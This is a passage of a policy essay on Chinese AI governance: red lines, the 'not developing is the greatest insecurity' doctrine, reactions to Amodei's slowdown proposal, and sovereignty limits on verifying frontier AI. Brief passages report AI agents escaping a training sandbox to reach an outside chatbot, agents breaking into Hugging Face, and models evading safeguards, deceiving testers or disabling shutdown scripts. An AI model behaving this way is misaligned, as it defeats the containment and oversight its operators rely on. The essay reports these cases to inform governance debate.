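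In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that turns red lines into a procedure for developers. A red line marks an intolerable level of risk, and a yellow line gives earlier warning. The framework covers risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and behaviours that could lead to loss of control. The laboratory applied the method to recent models and placed all of them in the green or yellow zones. The yellow line is the most useful part for a company because it gives staff time to add safeguards before a model becomes dangerous.

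*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, says the laboratory's framework "requires empirical testing of extreme risk capabilities before release". This requirement applies only to developers who adopt the framework, which is voluntary in China.

Later statements by scientists addressed governments more directly. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference noted that the Shanghai Consensus, issued that July, also called for red lines. In September the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 people, including Hinton and Bengio, and over 70 organisations signed it when it opened during the UN General Assembly. Its organisers offered examples instead of a fixed list, including AI in nuclear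 command, lethal autonomous weapons, self-replication and mass surveillance. A government could support some of these and reject others.

### The April 2026 initiative

Sixteen Chinese scientific associations published their own initiative on global AI governance in April 2026. *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* (Jiang, 2026) lists the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence among them. The China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for such societies, announced the initiative. CADE's *Chinese science organisations release global AI governance initiative* names the China Science and Technology Policy Research Association as coordinator.

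The 16 associations proposed making safety a "bottom-line requirement" for AI research and governance, so that the technology stays under human control. In support, they named loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" as potential systemic risks, alongside more familiar worries such as false information and privacy leaks. They listed self-replication as a risk to guard against, whereas the Beijing scientists had held two years earlier that no AI should be able to copy itself without human approval.

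Much of the initiative also follows official diplomacy, and a Chinese diplomat could have said almost all of it. The associations opposed "technological hegemony", defended each country's right to its own policies and backed a governance body under the UN. The text is semi-official, since scientific societies wrote it but an organisation under Party leadership announced it.

### Does China support AI red lines?

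Several foreign observers come close to saying that China supports AI red lines. ITU sees "a shared interest in hard safety boundaries" in the nuclear statement, and GCSP finds that Chinese and Western rules increasingly converge on testing for the same dangers. The claim combines four separate premises, and not all of them hold.

The Chinese state accepts some absolute limits on AI. Xi personally endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China has also said that it would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover little.

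Both limits concern particular military uses, so a company could train a model with every capability on the Beijing scientists' list without violating either. For the models themselves, Chinese officials have grades, a bottom line of human control and a plan to research guidelines. GCSP is right that Chinese testers increasingly examine the same capabilities as their foreign counterparts, but a test measures how dangerous a model is, and somebody still has to decide which result means that the company must stop.

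The scientists who draw capability red lines do not speak for China, although they are closer to the state than they would be in many countries. The state backs the Shanghai laboratory. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, called for joint restrictions on AI in fields related to weapons of mass destruction and for emergency protocols that could halt a model's deployment. Around 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. But Concordia AI observed that the official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. The regulator is willing to host such proposals. If its own standards committee used them in the promised guidelines on catastrophic risk, there would be a much stronger case that the scientists speak for China.

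Chinese law does not explicitly give anyone the power to act in extreme cases when an AI model crosses a red line. In late 2025, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of the unofficial drafts of an AI law, proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies under strict conditions. Chinese authorities have shut down online services using much less explicit powers, so the gap may matter less in practice than it would elsewhere. Zhou, however, wanted the law to define the triggers in advance, partly to prevent abuse. Developers would then know before training a model which results would lead to a suspension, as would foreign governments deciding whether to accept the same limit.

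## The argument that lack of development is the greatest insecurity

Red lines and risk grades deal with harm that AI might do, but Chinese diplomats also warn about the harm a country suffers when it has no AI. They have come to present this as a matter of security as well as fairness, a view summed up in the sentence 不发展是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity". If that is right, a safety measure that keeps AI away from poor countries can make the world less safe even if it also prevents accidents. Because *anquan* covers both safety and security, 不安全 means "unsafe" as well as "insecure", so the sentence can be used to answer worries about dangerous AI as easily as worries about invasion.

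### From Asian security to AI

The idea is older than China's AI diplomacy. In May 2014 Xi told a summit of Asian states in Shanghai that for most of them development meant the greatest security. In the same speech he set out a concept of "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security", which the 2023 Initiative asks all countries to uphold in governing AI. The Initiative does not repeat his claim about development, and gives development and security equal weight.

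Diplomats then moved closer to the claim. In July 2023 Ambassador Zhang Jun told the Security Council that equal access to AI was crucial for closing the gap between rich and poor countries. He treated access as a question of fairness and called safety "the bottom line" under a separate point (Zhang 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). Fifteen months later his successor, Fu Cong, treated access as a question of security. Fu told the Council that closing the digital divide was "a necessity to address security risks" and that developing countries shut out of technological progress "can easily become weak links in global security" (Fu 2024, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). He was talking about science and technology in general, but he offered China's AI capacity-building plan as the remedy.

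Neither ambassador used the sentence about the greatest insecurity. It is also missing from five other speeches on AI given between September 2024 and August 2026 by Wang Yi, Fu Cong, the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator Sun Xiaobo, and the deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu, who gave two of them. Sun came close to saying the reverse in Xi'an, comparing development and security to the two wings of a bird and adding, "When security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development" (Sun 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*).

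The claim appears almost word for word in the headline of *对话龚克* ("A conversation with Gong Ke"), an interview by Xu Luyi that the business outlet Caixin published on 28 October 2026. Gong is a scientist and educator, not an official. The first half of the headline states that development and safety must go together. The second half adds the word 才 (*cai*), giving roughly "it is *not developing* that is the greatest insecurity", which suggests a contrast with the view that AI itself is the danger. According to Caixin's summary, Gong thinks nobody can demand absolute safety and stand still, and he wants engineers to build ethical rules into their designs.

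So the bare sentence overstates what China has told other governments. The argument behind it is a real part of Chinese diplomacy, though, and it has three premises:

1. Countries without AI are exposed to poverty, dependence and attack.
2. This harm is present and certain, while harm from frontier AI is uncertain.
3. Access should therefore come first, and safety measures must not block it.

### Poverty, dependence and attack

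The evidence for this argument is strongest on poverty. In January 2026 Beate Trankmann, head of the UN Development Programme's China office, compared AI's potential with that of electricity and the Internet, though she expected it to change lives "for better, or worse" (Trankmann 2026, *Remarks by Ms Beate Trankmann at the Policy Dialogue on AI*). At the UN in September 2025, China's Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said China's plan had helped people in fields including health care, crop yields and early warning of disasters (Ma 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). Countries without such tools miss real benefits, whether or not China's figures are accurate.

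Chinese scholars are blunter than the diplomats about dependence. A July 2026 Fudan University study by Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues gives three reasons for an enlarged BRICS group of emerging economies to cooperate on AI. One is "security needs", which includes escaping the "technological constraints" and "rule monopoly" of developed countries. Fudan's scholars do not speak for the government, but Fu's point about "weak links" rests on the same assumption that exclusion is a security problem.

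The claim about attack has the least support. Fu mentioned cyberattacks, espionage and online terrorist recruitment, but gave no example of a developing country that came to harm because it lacked AI. Such harm is plausible, since a ministry without analysts or modern tools may not notice for months that somebody has broken into its network, and criminals can then use its machines to attack others.

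The best objection is that acquiring AI need not solve any of these problems except poverty. A hospital that keeps paper records is inefficient, but nobody abroad can lock its files and demand a ransom. Once it connects its wards to an AI service, somebody can, unless the hospital also pays for protection. A country can also remain dependent, but on a different supplier. *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展* (Meng Yaxu, 2026), a report on the news site Phoenix, explains the slogan that Guangxi, a southern Chinese region bordering Vietnam, uses for its AI trade with South-East Asia: Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou do the research, Guangxi adapts the products, and South-East Asian countries apply them. Under that division of labour, South-East Asian countries get useful tools but remain customers. China's diplomats partly answer this objection by also promising training and joint research, since an engineer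 who learns to adapt a model depends less on its seller.

### Certain harm against uncertain harm

Xiao (2026), vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, wrote *China's vision for global AI governance* just before the 2026 World AI Conference. It argues that for many countries of the Global South, uses of AI in health, education and farming are "often more immediate than debates over frontier model governance". Fu went further in 2024, saying he was particularly worried that "man-made divisions" between countries would do more damage to international peace than the risks of the technology itself, though he gave no estimate of either.

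A harm can be uncertain and still deserve more attention if it would be large enough. Suppose a safety test delays a new model by three months. Clinics that would have used the model lose better diagnoses during that time, and some patients may die as a result. If the test has a small chance of catching a model that would help somebody start a pandemic, its expected benefit could be many times greater than that loss. Much of the benefit would go to the same clinics, because poor countries have the fewest hospital beds and the least vaccine capacity. But if the delay is ten years, or if the measure permanently excludes some countries while others carry on, the certain losses grow and the test may prevent very little. The premise is therefore a fairly good reason to reject permanent exclusion, but a poor reason to reject a short test.

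It has also become harder to treat loss-of-control behaviour as uncertain or hypothetical. TC260's third Framework, of September 2026, lists models that evade safeguards as a present risk. Hu (2026), in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* ("With loss-of-control incidents frequent, does AI need to slow down?"), described a case in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was trying to find out who wrote a blog post. Its search tool failed and the network blocked Google and Bing, so the agent found a flaw in the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which OpenAI was training it, and connected to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised its highest alarm within 12 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They stopped the training run after two and a half hours, and the damage was slight.

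### Whether access should come first

The premise that lack of development is the greatest insecurity can mean that nobody should use safety as an excuse to keep other countries out of AI. It can also mean that countries should get AI first and deal with its dangers later.

Chinese officials clearly hold the weaker view. Ma told the UN that all countries "have the right to AI development" and urged them to resist "overstretching" national security. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, which announced the capacity-building plan, Wang (2024) asked countries not to "erect walls, decouple or discriminate". Such passages mainly target American chip export controls.

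Fu and Zhang do not hold the stronger view, at least in these speeches. Fu called safety and control "the bottom-line requirement for technology development" in the same speech as his remark about weak links. Zhang, a Chinese ambassador, went further and proposed a safety measure that would block some development. He wanted leading technology companies to avoid "developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences".

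*Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a University of Lodz study, finds that the central feature of China's AI language at the UN in 2024 and 2025 was the "deliberate use of normative ambiguity". The phrase "equal emphasis on development and security" fits that description well, because a government that wants more AI and a government that wants stricter tests can both agree to it. It is harder to know whether the ambiguity is deliberate, since wording that has to suit nearly two hundred states tends to be vague whatever its drafters intend.

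The most serious objection to putting access first is that each additional group with a capable model might misuse it, for example to attack a power grid or look for a way to make a poison. China's diplomats acknowledge this risk. Zhang told the Council that abuse of AI by terrorists or extremists would be "a significant threat to international peace and security".

The reply is that defenders need capable models too. For example, after escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, to analyse the intrusion. The Straits Times reported that more tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the forensic work. A rule that allowed only a few trusted firms to hold capable models would have left Hugging Face worse off.

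Hugging Face is only one case, and a favourable one for the reply. It employs skilled engineers who knew what to look for, whereas a small country's interior ministry would need such people before it could use the model. The reply is also much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because cyberattacks are easier to defend against. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but a health service facing a new pathogen needs a vaccine, a factory and months of work, and a capable model shortens only part of that.

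The risk of misuse also depends on what people get access to. A farmer who photographs a sick plant and receives advice gains no dangerous ability, but someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards might. Most of what China offers poorer countries as capacity-building is training, infrastructure and applications, which are much closer to the farmer's case. The misuse objection is therefore weak against those offers. It is strong against any claim that everyone should have the most capable models, but that claim belongs to the debate over open models.

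### The risks in the two capacity-building texts

The General Assembly resolution of July 2024 and China's Capacity-Building Action Plan of September 2024 both treat the gap in AI capacity between countries as the main danger and more AI as the remedy.

China's delegation to the OPCW described the resolution in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题"新兴技术"下的发言* (October 2024) as a response to developing countries' wish to develop AI on equal terms, use it peacefully and share knowledge about it. The delegation called the text the world's first consensus document devoted to AI capacity-building. The resolution does not mention loss of control or dangerous model capabilities, or address what developers should do before releasing a model.

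China gave that explanation at the OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The organisation's most obvious worry about AI is a model that helps somebody make a nerve agent, but China's delegates started from the danger of having too little AI, opening with the digital divide, the resolution and the plan. On risk, they spoke in general terms about avoiding malicious use and abuse. They also hoped, sensibly, that the organisation would get its members to discuss AI together with chemical safety and security.

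The plan names slightly more risks. According to Wang, the last of its five areas of work is safety, in which China offers to share testing practices and proposes to "jointly address ethical dilemmas and security risks". Another area covers data security. Wang also said that China was making sure "AI is always under human control", but he was describing domestic policy. The plan does not ask other countries to do the same or offer to help them do it. His account of the plan also does not mention misuse by terrorists, which the 2023 Initiative had named.

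This is partly to be expected. Officials who attend a two-week course in Shanghai do not train frontier models, and a programme on crop forecasting does not need to cover models that deceive their testers. But a hospital administrator does need to know whether a model is safe to buy, and testing can be taught. China could choose to include quite demanding content under the line about sharing evaluation practices.

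The follow-up to the Initiative has paid little attention to risk. Opening the second workshop at Tsinghua in May 2025, Ma (2025), in *Developing AI for Good and for All*, mentioned misuse and human control only when summarising the Initiative. A year later, the diplomatic group on the subject that China and Zambia lead had held four open meetings and three workshops for nearly 200 representatives, according to Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*. Fu's three points for the group's future were applications, practical cooperation and a larger role for poorer countries in governance. The only AI risk he named was that it might become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". Wang warned in 2024 that a "biased or selective approach" to governance would not work, but his own programme is selective in favouring access.

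### The pacing proposal of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay that leading laboratories "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require cooperation with China. According to Hu, he also wanted every frontier company to have an outside team that checks its safety practices. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

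The essay contained a second proposal aimed at China. Amodei wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. Under the two proposals, China would have had to slow down together with the Americans and stay behind them.

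In one of its two replies, on 14 September, the Foreign Ministry responded to what it called claims that a Chinese AI advantage would threaten American national security. It said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026), which reprinted the statement. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) likewise presents the statement as a reply to the restrictions on chips. Despite that headline, the ministry's words were about the supposed Chinese threat.

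The next day, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun took a question about warnings from American AI experts and answered much more sympathetically. He said that the faster AI develops, the more important it is "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". The Chinese version, which Meng quotes, uses *shikong* for "getting out of control". Guo added that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone, and he backed a leading role for the UN. He neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace. Stan reports that the commerce ministry also commented on the essay.

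The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in the Global Times, a Party-owned tabloid that often takes a harsher tone than China's diplomats, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) shows. Stan's headline credits the phrase to "Beijing". The editorial claimed that Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI. It also claimed that excluding China from AI innovation would markedly increase the risks of trial and error and of loss of control, according to Anadolu Agency's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026). This applies the development doctrine to frontier AI by treating exclusion as a cause of the accident that Amodei fears. The claim has some merit, since developers who cannot share findings will repeat each other's mistakes, but it is weakened by the fact that a lack of chips also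 slows the development of dangerous models.

In a Global Times report republished by People's Daily as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an expert called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". Two days later, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) cited Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American debate as united in containing China. On 18 September, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) conceded that "legitimate safety concerns around AI require global discussion", but pointed out that the companies calling for a slowdown were still buying computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. This is an argument about the companies' sincerity, so it would lose its force if they did slow down.

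Hu's article, published two weeks later, is the closest the state press comes to treating the idea separately from Amodei's other views. It reports his call for companies to slow down together and the replies of American critics such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who thinks companies don't have to choose between safety and speed. It leaves out Amodei's views on chips and the democratic lead, and accuses nobody of Cold War tactics. Hu concludes that neglecting safety and worrying about it too much both seem unwise. The scientist Zeng Yi had already advised slowing down a little in a People's Daily piece that January. Chinese editors are evidently willing to print the idea when it does not come with a plan to keep China behind.

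South-East Asian AI ministers heard the development argument that same week, when they met Chinese officials on 17 September in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi. The meeting's theme was governance and a safe future. Chen Gang, Guangxi's Party secretary, told the ministers to learn to use both the accelerator and the brake, repeating an image that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had used at Davos. One of the meeting's five points of agreement was that countries cannot give up developing AI just because it carries risks. Meng's report sets this beside Amodei's essay as though it were a reply. But Amodei wanted the most advanced developers to improve their models more slowly, not for anyone to give up AI. A Vietnamese or Zambian clinic could still use every model that already exists. Gong's warning against standing still does not address that proposal either.

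The doctrine is a stronger argument against chip restrictions than against pacing. Cutting off hardware keeps some countries from developing AI, and it is fair to ask how that harms them. Slowing frontier development would mostly affect a handful of companies in the United States and China. China already has AI (its developers had released Kimi K3 two months earlier), so it needs a different reason to refuse pacing.

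Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms, because Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and has spent years narrowing the gap. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei's worries and the Chinese government's, and pointed to the third Framework's passages on agents, cyberattacks and self-improving AI. The two judgments are compatible. Chinese standards already let developers commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed the independent monitors that Anthropic wants inside AI companies. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that either government was ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

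## Sovereignty and international oversight of advanced AI

A joint slowdown by American and Chinese developers, or any international rule against training or releasing a dangerous model, would work only if someone could check that the parties were complying. Checking may require a government to let outsiders see what its companies are doing, and China's texts on AI contain sovereignty clauses that a government could cite to refuse.

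### What the sovereignty clauses say

*More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper that China's State Council Information Office released on 17 June, is the fullest Chinese statement on sovereignty. It promotes Xi's 2025 Global Governance Initiative, which covers the whole international order and is separate from the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Only a few of its paragraphs are about AI. The table compares the white paper with the 2023 Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and Xi's Shanghai speech, which Xinhua published in full as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

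| Subject | Initiative, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | White paper, June 2026 | Xi, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | AI suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws" | "respecting national sovereignty" is a guiding principle | Sovereign equality is "the supreme norm regulating state-to-state relations" | The word does not appear |
| National paths | "full respect for differences in policies and practices" | Respect for "developmental differences" | "Coexistence in diversity" | AI should not undermine "the uniqueness of cultures" |
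| Exclusive groups | Opposes groups that "obstruct other countries from developing AI" | Not mentioned | Condemns "exclusive groups and blocs" | AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" |
| National security | Opposes "unilateral coercive measures" | Asks only for fewer technology barriers | Some countries have "overstretched the concept of national security" | Opposes "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" |
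| United Nations | Supports talks in the UN on an institution to govern AI | "the main channel" | "a central role" | "the important role" |

The Initiative's clause on sovereignty protects countries that buy AI by giving their governments more power to oversee it. Under the clause, exporters must obey local law, so Kenya's health ministry could require an American or Chinese company to submit test results before selling it a diagnostic model. The clause does not address foreign oversight of developers in their home countries.

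The complaints about exclusive groups and national security are mostly about American policy. In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Ng and Chan (2026) discuss Xi's remark on "overstretching" alongside the American-led restrictions that keep advanced technology from China, and call it a longstanding complaint. They also describe Pax Silica, a group led by the United States that works on AI supply chains with Japan, Britain, India and others. The 2023 clause opposes groups of this kind. The 2025 plan contains neither complaint. Since the complaints are old, the plan probably omits them because it was a conference text meant for wide support, not because China's position had changed. On the day the white paper came out, Zhou Haibing of China's economic planning agency said that the country firmly rejected "closed and exclusive development models" (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation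 in global AI cooperation body*).

Xi's reference to an "important role" for the UN, made a day after the WAICO signing, is poor evidence that China was making room for its own organisation. The phrase sounds weaker than "main channel" or "central role", but the official English is an unreliable guide to such differences, and two months later the Foreign Ministry again backed the UN for the main role.

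The State Council Information Office's white paper adds little on frontier risk. It calls for AI governance to guard "the red line of security and ethics" but does not explain what would cross that line. It names the misuse of AI as a danger and asks for human control only over weapon systems. But it does list AI among the fields that have gaps in their rules and urgently need better governance.

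### Five forms of oversight

None of these clauses mentions inspectors, so whether they conflict with oversight depends on what the oversight involves. For frontier AI it could include five measures, listed here from the least intrusive to the most:

- Incident reports: a developer or government tells others when a model has caused serious harm or come close, for example by breaking out of a test environment.
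- Shared tests: countries agree on how to test models for dangerous abilities, and accept each other's results or run the tests together.
- Compute reporting: developers or data-centre owners declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power ("compute"), which is a rough guide to how capable the model will be.
- Licences: a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model above some threshold.
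- Inspections: outsiders visit companies and data centres to check what they have declared.

Reports, test results and declarations depend on developers' honesty unless someone can verify them, so a system without inspections could fail when a developer has something to hide. The four Chinese texts support two of the measures in general terms and do not mention the other three.

| Measure | Closest wording in the four texts | Position |
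|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Share information on AI risks and threats, and develop emergency response (2025) | Support, without a duty to report |
| Shared tests | Testing based on risk levels (2023); mutual recognition of safety assessments (2025) | Support, without common thresholds |
| Compute reporting | A unified standard system for computing power (2025) | No mention |
| Licences | Management by tier and category (2023 and 2025) | No mention |
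| Inspections | AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced" (2023) | No mention |

The 2025 plan does not specify who should report AI incidents, to whom, or how quickly. China has accepted a much firmer duty in public health. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, and the white paper presents China as a leader in revising those rules. Companies in China already have instructions to notify regulators about AI incidents. 央广网 reported that Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry bodies could also pass incident notices on to security firms and companies that use AI. An international version would need foreign recipients, possibly through a bilateral channel with the United States.

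Shared tests have the most support. In the 2025 plan, China asks leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, one country accepts a certificate from another country's laboratory instead of repeating the test, as customs authorities often do for electrical goods. This saves money for an importer without its own testers, but it doesn't give that importer access to the model. The plan lists the platforms as help for developing countries, not as a check on the leading ones.

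Testing is another weak point. TC260's second Framework called for an AI safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this one of the Framework's most notable recommendations, but noted that the science of measuring AI risk is immature in China and everywhere else. Two governments cannot recognise each other's results until they agree on what counts as failing a test. Chinese industry has made some preparations through a voluntary framework of safety commitments, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others released at the July 2025 World AI Conference. It added international cooperation and frontier risks to an earlier set of commitments, and the academy planned to implement it through disclosure and test verification, according to the technology site IT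 Home.

In its 2025 plan, China treats computing power as something to build and share. It asks countries to build data centres faster and help the Global South use them, but does not ask anyone to declare a training run. The proposed standard system could still be useful for reporting, because declarations from two countries are comparable only if both measure compute in the same way. Within China, TC260 went further in 2024 by suggesting registration of systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity.

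China's domestic practice differs most from its international proposals on licensing. Chinese companies must file many public AI services with a regulator, but the proposals do not ask other governments to require the same. They do not stop a country from requiring a licence, and their clause on obeying local law would oblige Chinese exporters to apply for one. An international licence would be harder to reconcile with the proposals, because a foreign body would decide whether a Chinese company could train a model.

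The Initiative calls for AI that can be reviewed and monitored but does not specify who would review it. TC260 came closer to arguing for outside access in the third Framework, which lists the opacity of closed models among the safety risks of models. The makers of closed models do not publish the learned numbers ("weights") that run them, and they design the safety mechanisms alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit. Most leading closed models are American, so the criticism does China little harm. But it applies equally to a Chinese company that keeps its strongest model private, and a Chinese delegation that wanted inspections could cite it.

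### When a chip embargo counts as a safety risk

TC260 also treats foreign export controls as a safety risk. The third Framework's chapter on inherent risks lists the supply chain among the risks to computing facilities, alongside flawed or compromised chips and weak software components. The committee warns that "certain countries" (个别国家) use technological monopolies, export controls and other coercive measures to block the global AI supply chain, and that there is a prominent risk of chips, software, tools and services being cut off. The first Framework contained a similar clause in 2024, and the 2023 Initiative makes nearly the same complaint as a point of diplomacy.

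Inherent risks are meant to be flaws in the AI itself, so a decision in Washington to cut off supply does not fit the category. The classification is still defensible because TC260 writes cybersecurity standards, and cybersecurity specialists count a system's availability as part of its security, along with secrecy and protection against tampering. If a hospital relies on a foreign model to read scans and the supplier withdraws it overnight, patients suffer even though the model never made a mistake. A supplier can also stop sending repairs for known faults, which leaves the system open to attackers.

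The term "inherent risks", which Xi used in Shanghai, could cause difficulty in negotiations. If American and Chinese officials agreed to cooperate on these risks, the Americans would expect to discuss models that deceive their testers, which TC260 lists under that heading. The Chinese could also raise chip exports, because TC260 lists them there too. Washington justifies its chip controls on security grounds, so each side could describe the other's safety measure as the danger. Xi objects to stretching national security to cover trade in AI, but TC260 includes that trade in its own definition of safety.

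Linking trade and safety need not ruin a negotiation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons accepted checks on their facilities in return for recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A government that wanted Chinese laboratories to accept inspections could offer more reliable access to chips. Amodei's proposals instead combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls. Officials who want to keep trade out of a safety text can name the behaviour that worries them, such as a model disabling its shutdown script, instead of relying on the words "safety" or *anquan*.

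The supply dispute also complicates compute reporting. Chips that can confirm their own location could be used to verify a declared training run. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location checks to stop smuggling, the Cyberspace Administration summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A location check meant to reassure inspectors can look like a foreign spying device to the country that buys the chip, and TC260's list of risks includes backdoors in chips. Both countries would be more likely to accept a scheme that engineers from each had designed and examined.

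### What WAICO can require of its members

WAICO is the only treaty body that China has founded for AI, so its agreement is the obvious place to look for binding safety duties. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the published ratification decision. It is unclear whether the full text is officially public. When China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the signing, it summarised the agreement in three sentences and did not reproduce the articles. Magliveras discusses individual articles, so at least one outside scholar has worked from a text.

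The ministry's summary describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and governance and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary mentions no duty on members to make AI safe. Magliveras's fuller account does not list any of the five measures as a duty on members, or describe any power for the organisation to investigate or penalise members over safety.

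The Council's two-thirds voting rule constrains members more than the sovereignty clauses might suggest. The 2023 Initiative calls for decisions by consensus, but by accepting the rule China has agreed that a majority may outvote a member. If the Council ever voted on binding safety principles, the rule would make it harder for one reluctant government to block them.

Membership limits what such principles could achieve. The original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, with the rest from Africa and Asia, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States was not among them. A rule on frontier models would bind Moonshot and Alibaba but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Chinese government, which insists on equal rules, would have little reason to accept that. Yicai reported that Foreign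 Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, explaining the ratification, said the organisation's focus was practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

WAICO resembles the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, another recent organisation that China started and one that the white paper praises. Thirty-three countries founded the mediation body in 2025 to help governments settle disputes. A mediator cannot impose a settlement, so the body works only where both sides agree to use it. WAICO likewise depends mainly on what its members choose to do. It could still be useful for oversight, for example by giving small countries a common form for incident reports.

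### Sovereignty as a bar to verification

Taken literally, the sovereignty language gives a government several ways to refuse inspectors. If sovereign equality is the "supreme norm", it overrides an inspector's authority whenever the two conflict. Under the Initiative's consensus rule, any participant could block a verification scheme. A government could also present its refusal as one of the "differences in policies and practices" that others should respect. The white paper puts respect for cyber sovereignty first among China's four principles for governing the internet, and a government could easily invoke it to keep inspectors out of a data centre.

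Domestic politics adds to the difficulty, because inspectors who studied a Chinese model's training data and filters would also see how its developer had made it comply with political censorship. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on how AI treaties might fail, criticises much of the research on them for treating the signatories as abstract variables. It judges proposals by how they would "go down in Zhongnanhai", the compound in Beijing where China's leaders work.

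China has refused this kind of access before. In July 2021 it rejected the WHO's plan for a second study of the origins of COVID-19, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Chinese officials had already let an international team into the city that January, so they were refusing a more intrusive check that carried a risk of blame. An investigation after an AI disaster would create the same pressures.

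### The nuclear and chemical precedents

China has admitted inspectors to sensitive sites for decades. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1984, and under an agreement in force since 1989 the agency can inspect civilian nuclear facilities that China chooses to list. An additional protocol, in force since 2002, gives the agency more information. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, so it does not have to open its military sites.

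The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match. China has been a party since it took effect in 1997. Each member declares its relevant chemical plants, including private ones, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them to check that the chemicals match the declaration. They have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, although none has done so. The same basic rules apply to every member, which fits the white paper's demand that international law apply "equally and universally".

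The convention also lets the host of a challenge inspection protect secrets by covering sensitive equipment, removing papers and logging off its computers, as long as it tries to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. This is a sensible compromise for a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the pipes and tanks, but it would defeat an inspection of an AI company, because the evidence is on the computers. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre from the outside, but they would need access to records or software to know whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. A model is also much easier to hide than a stock of nerve agent, since a company can copy it to another site in minutes.

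China had a particular reason to want the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical weapons it left in China after the Second World War. Verification gave China something it could not easily have obtained alone.

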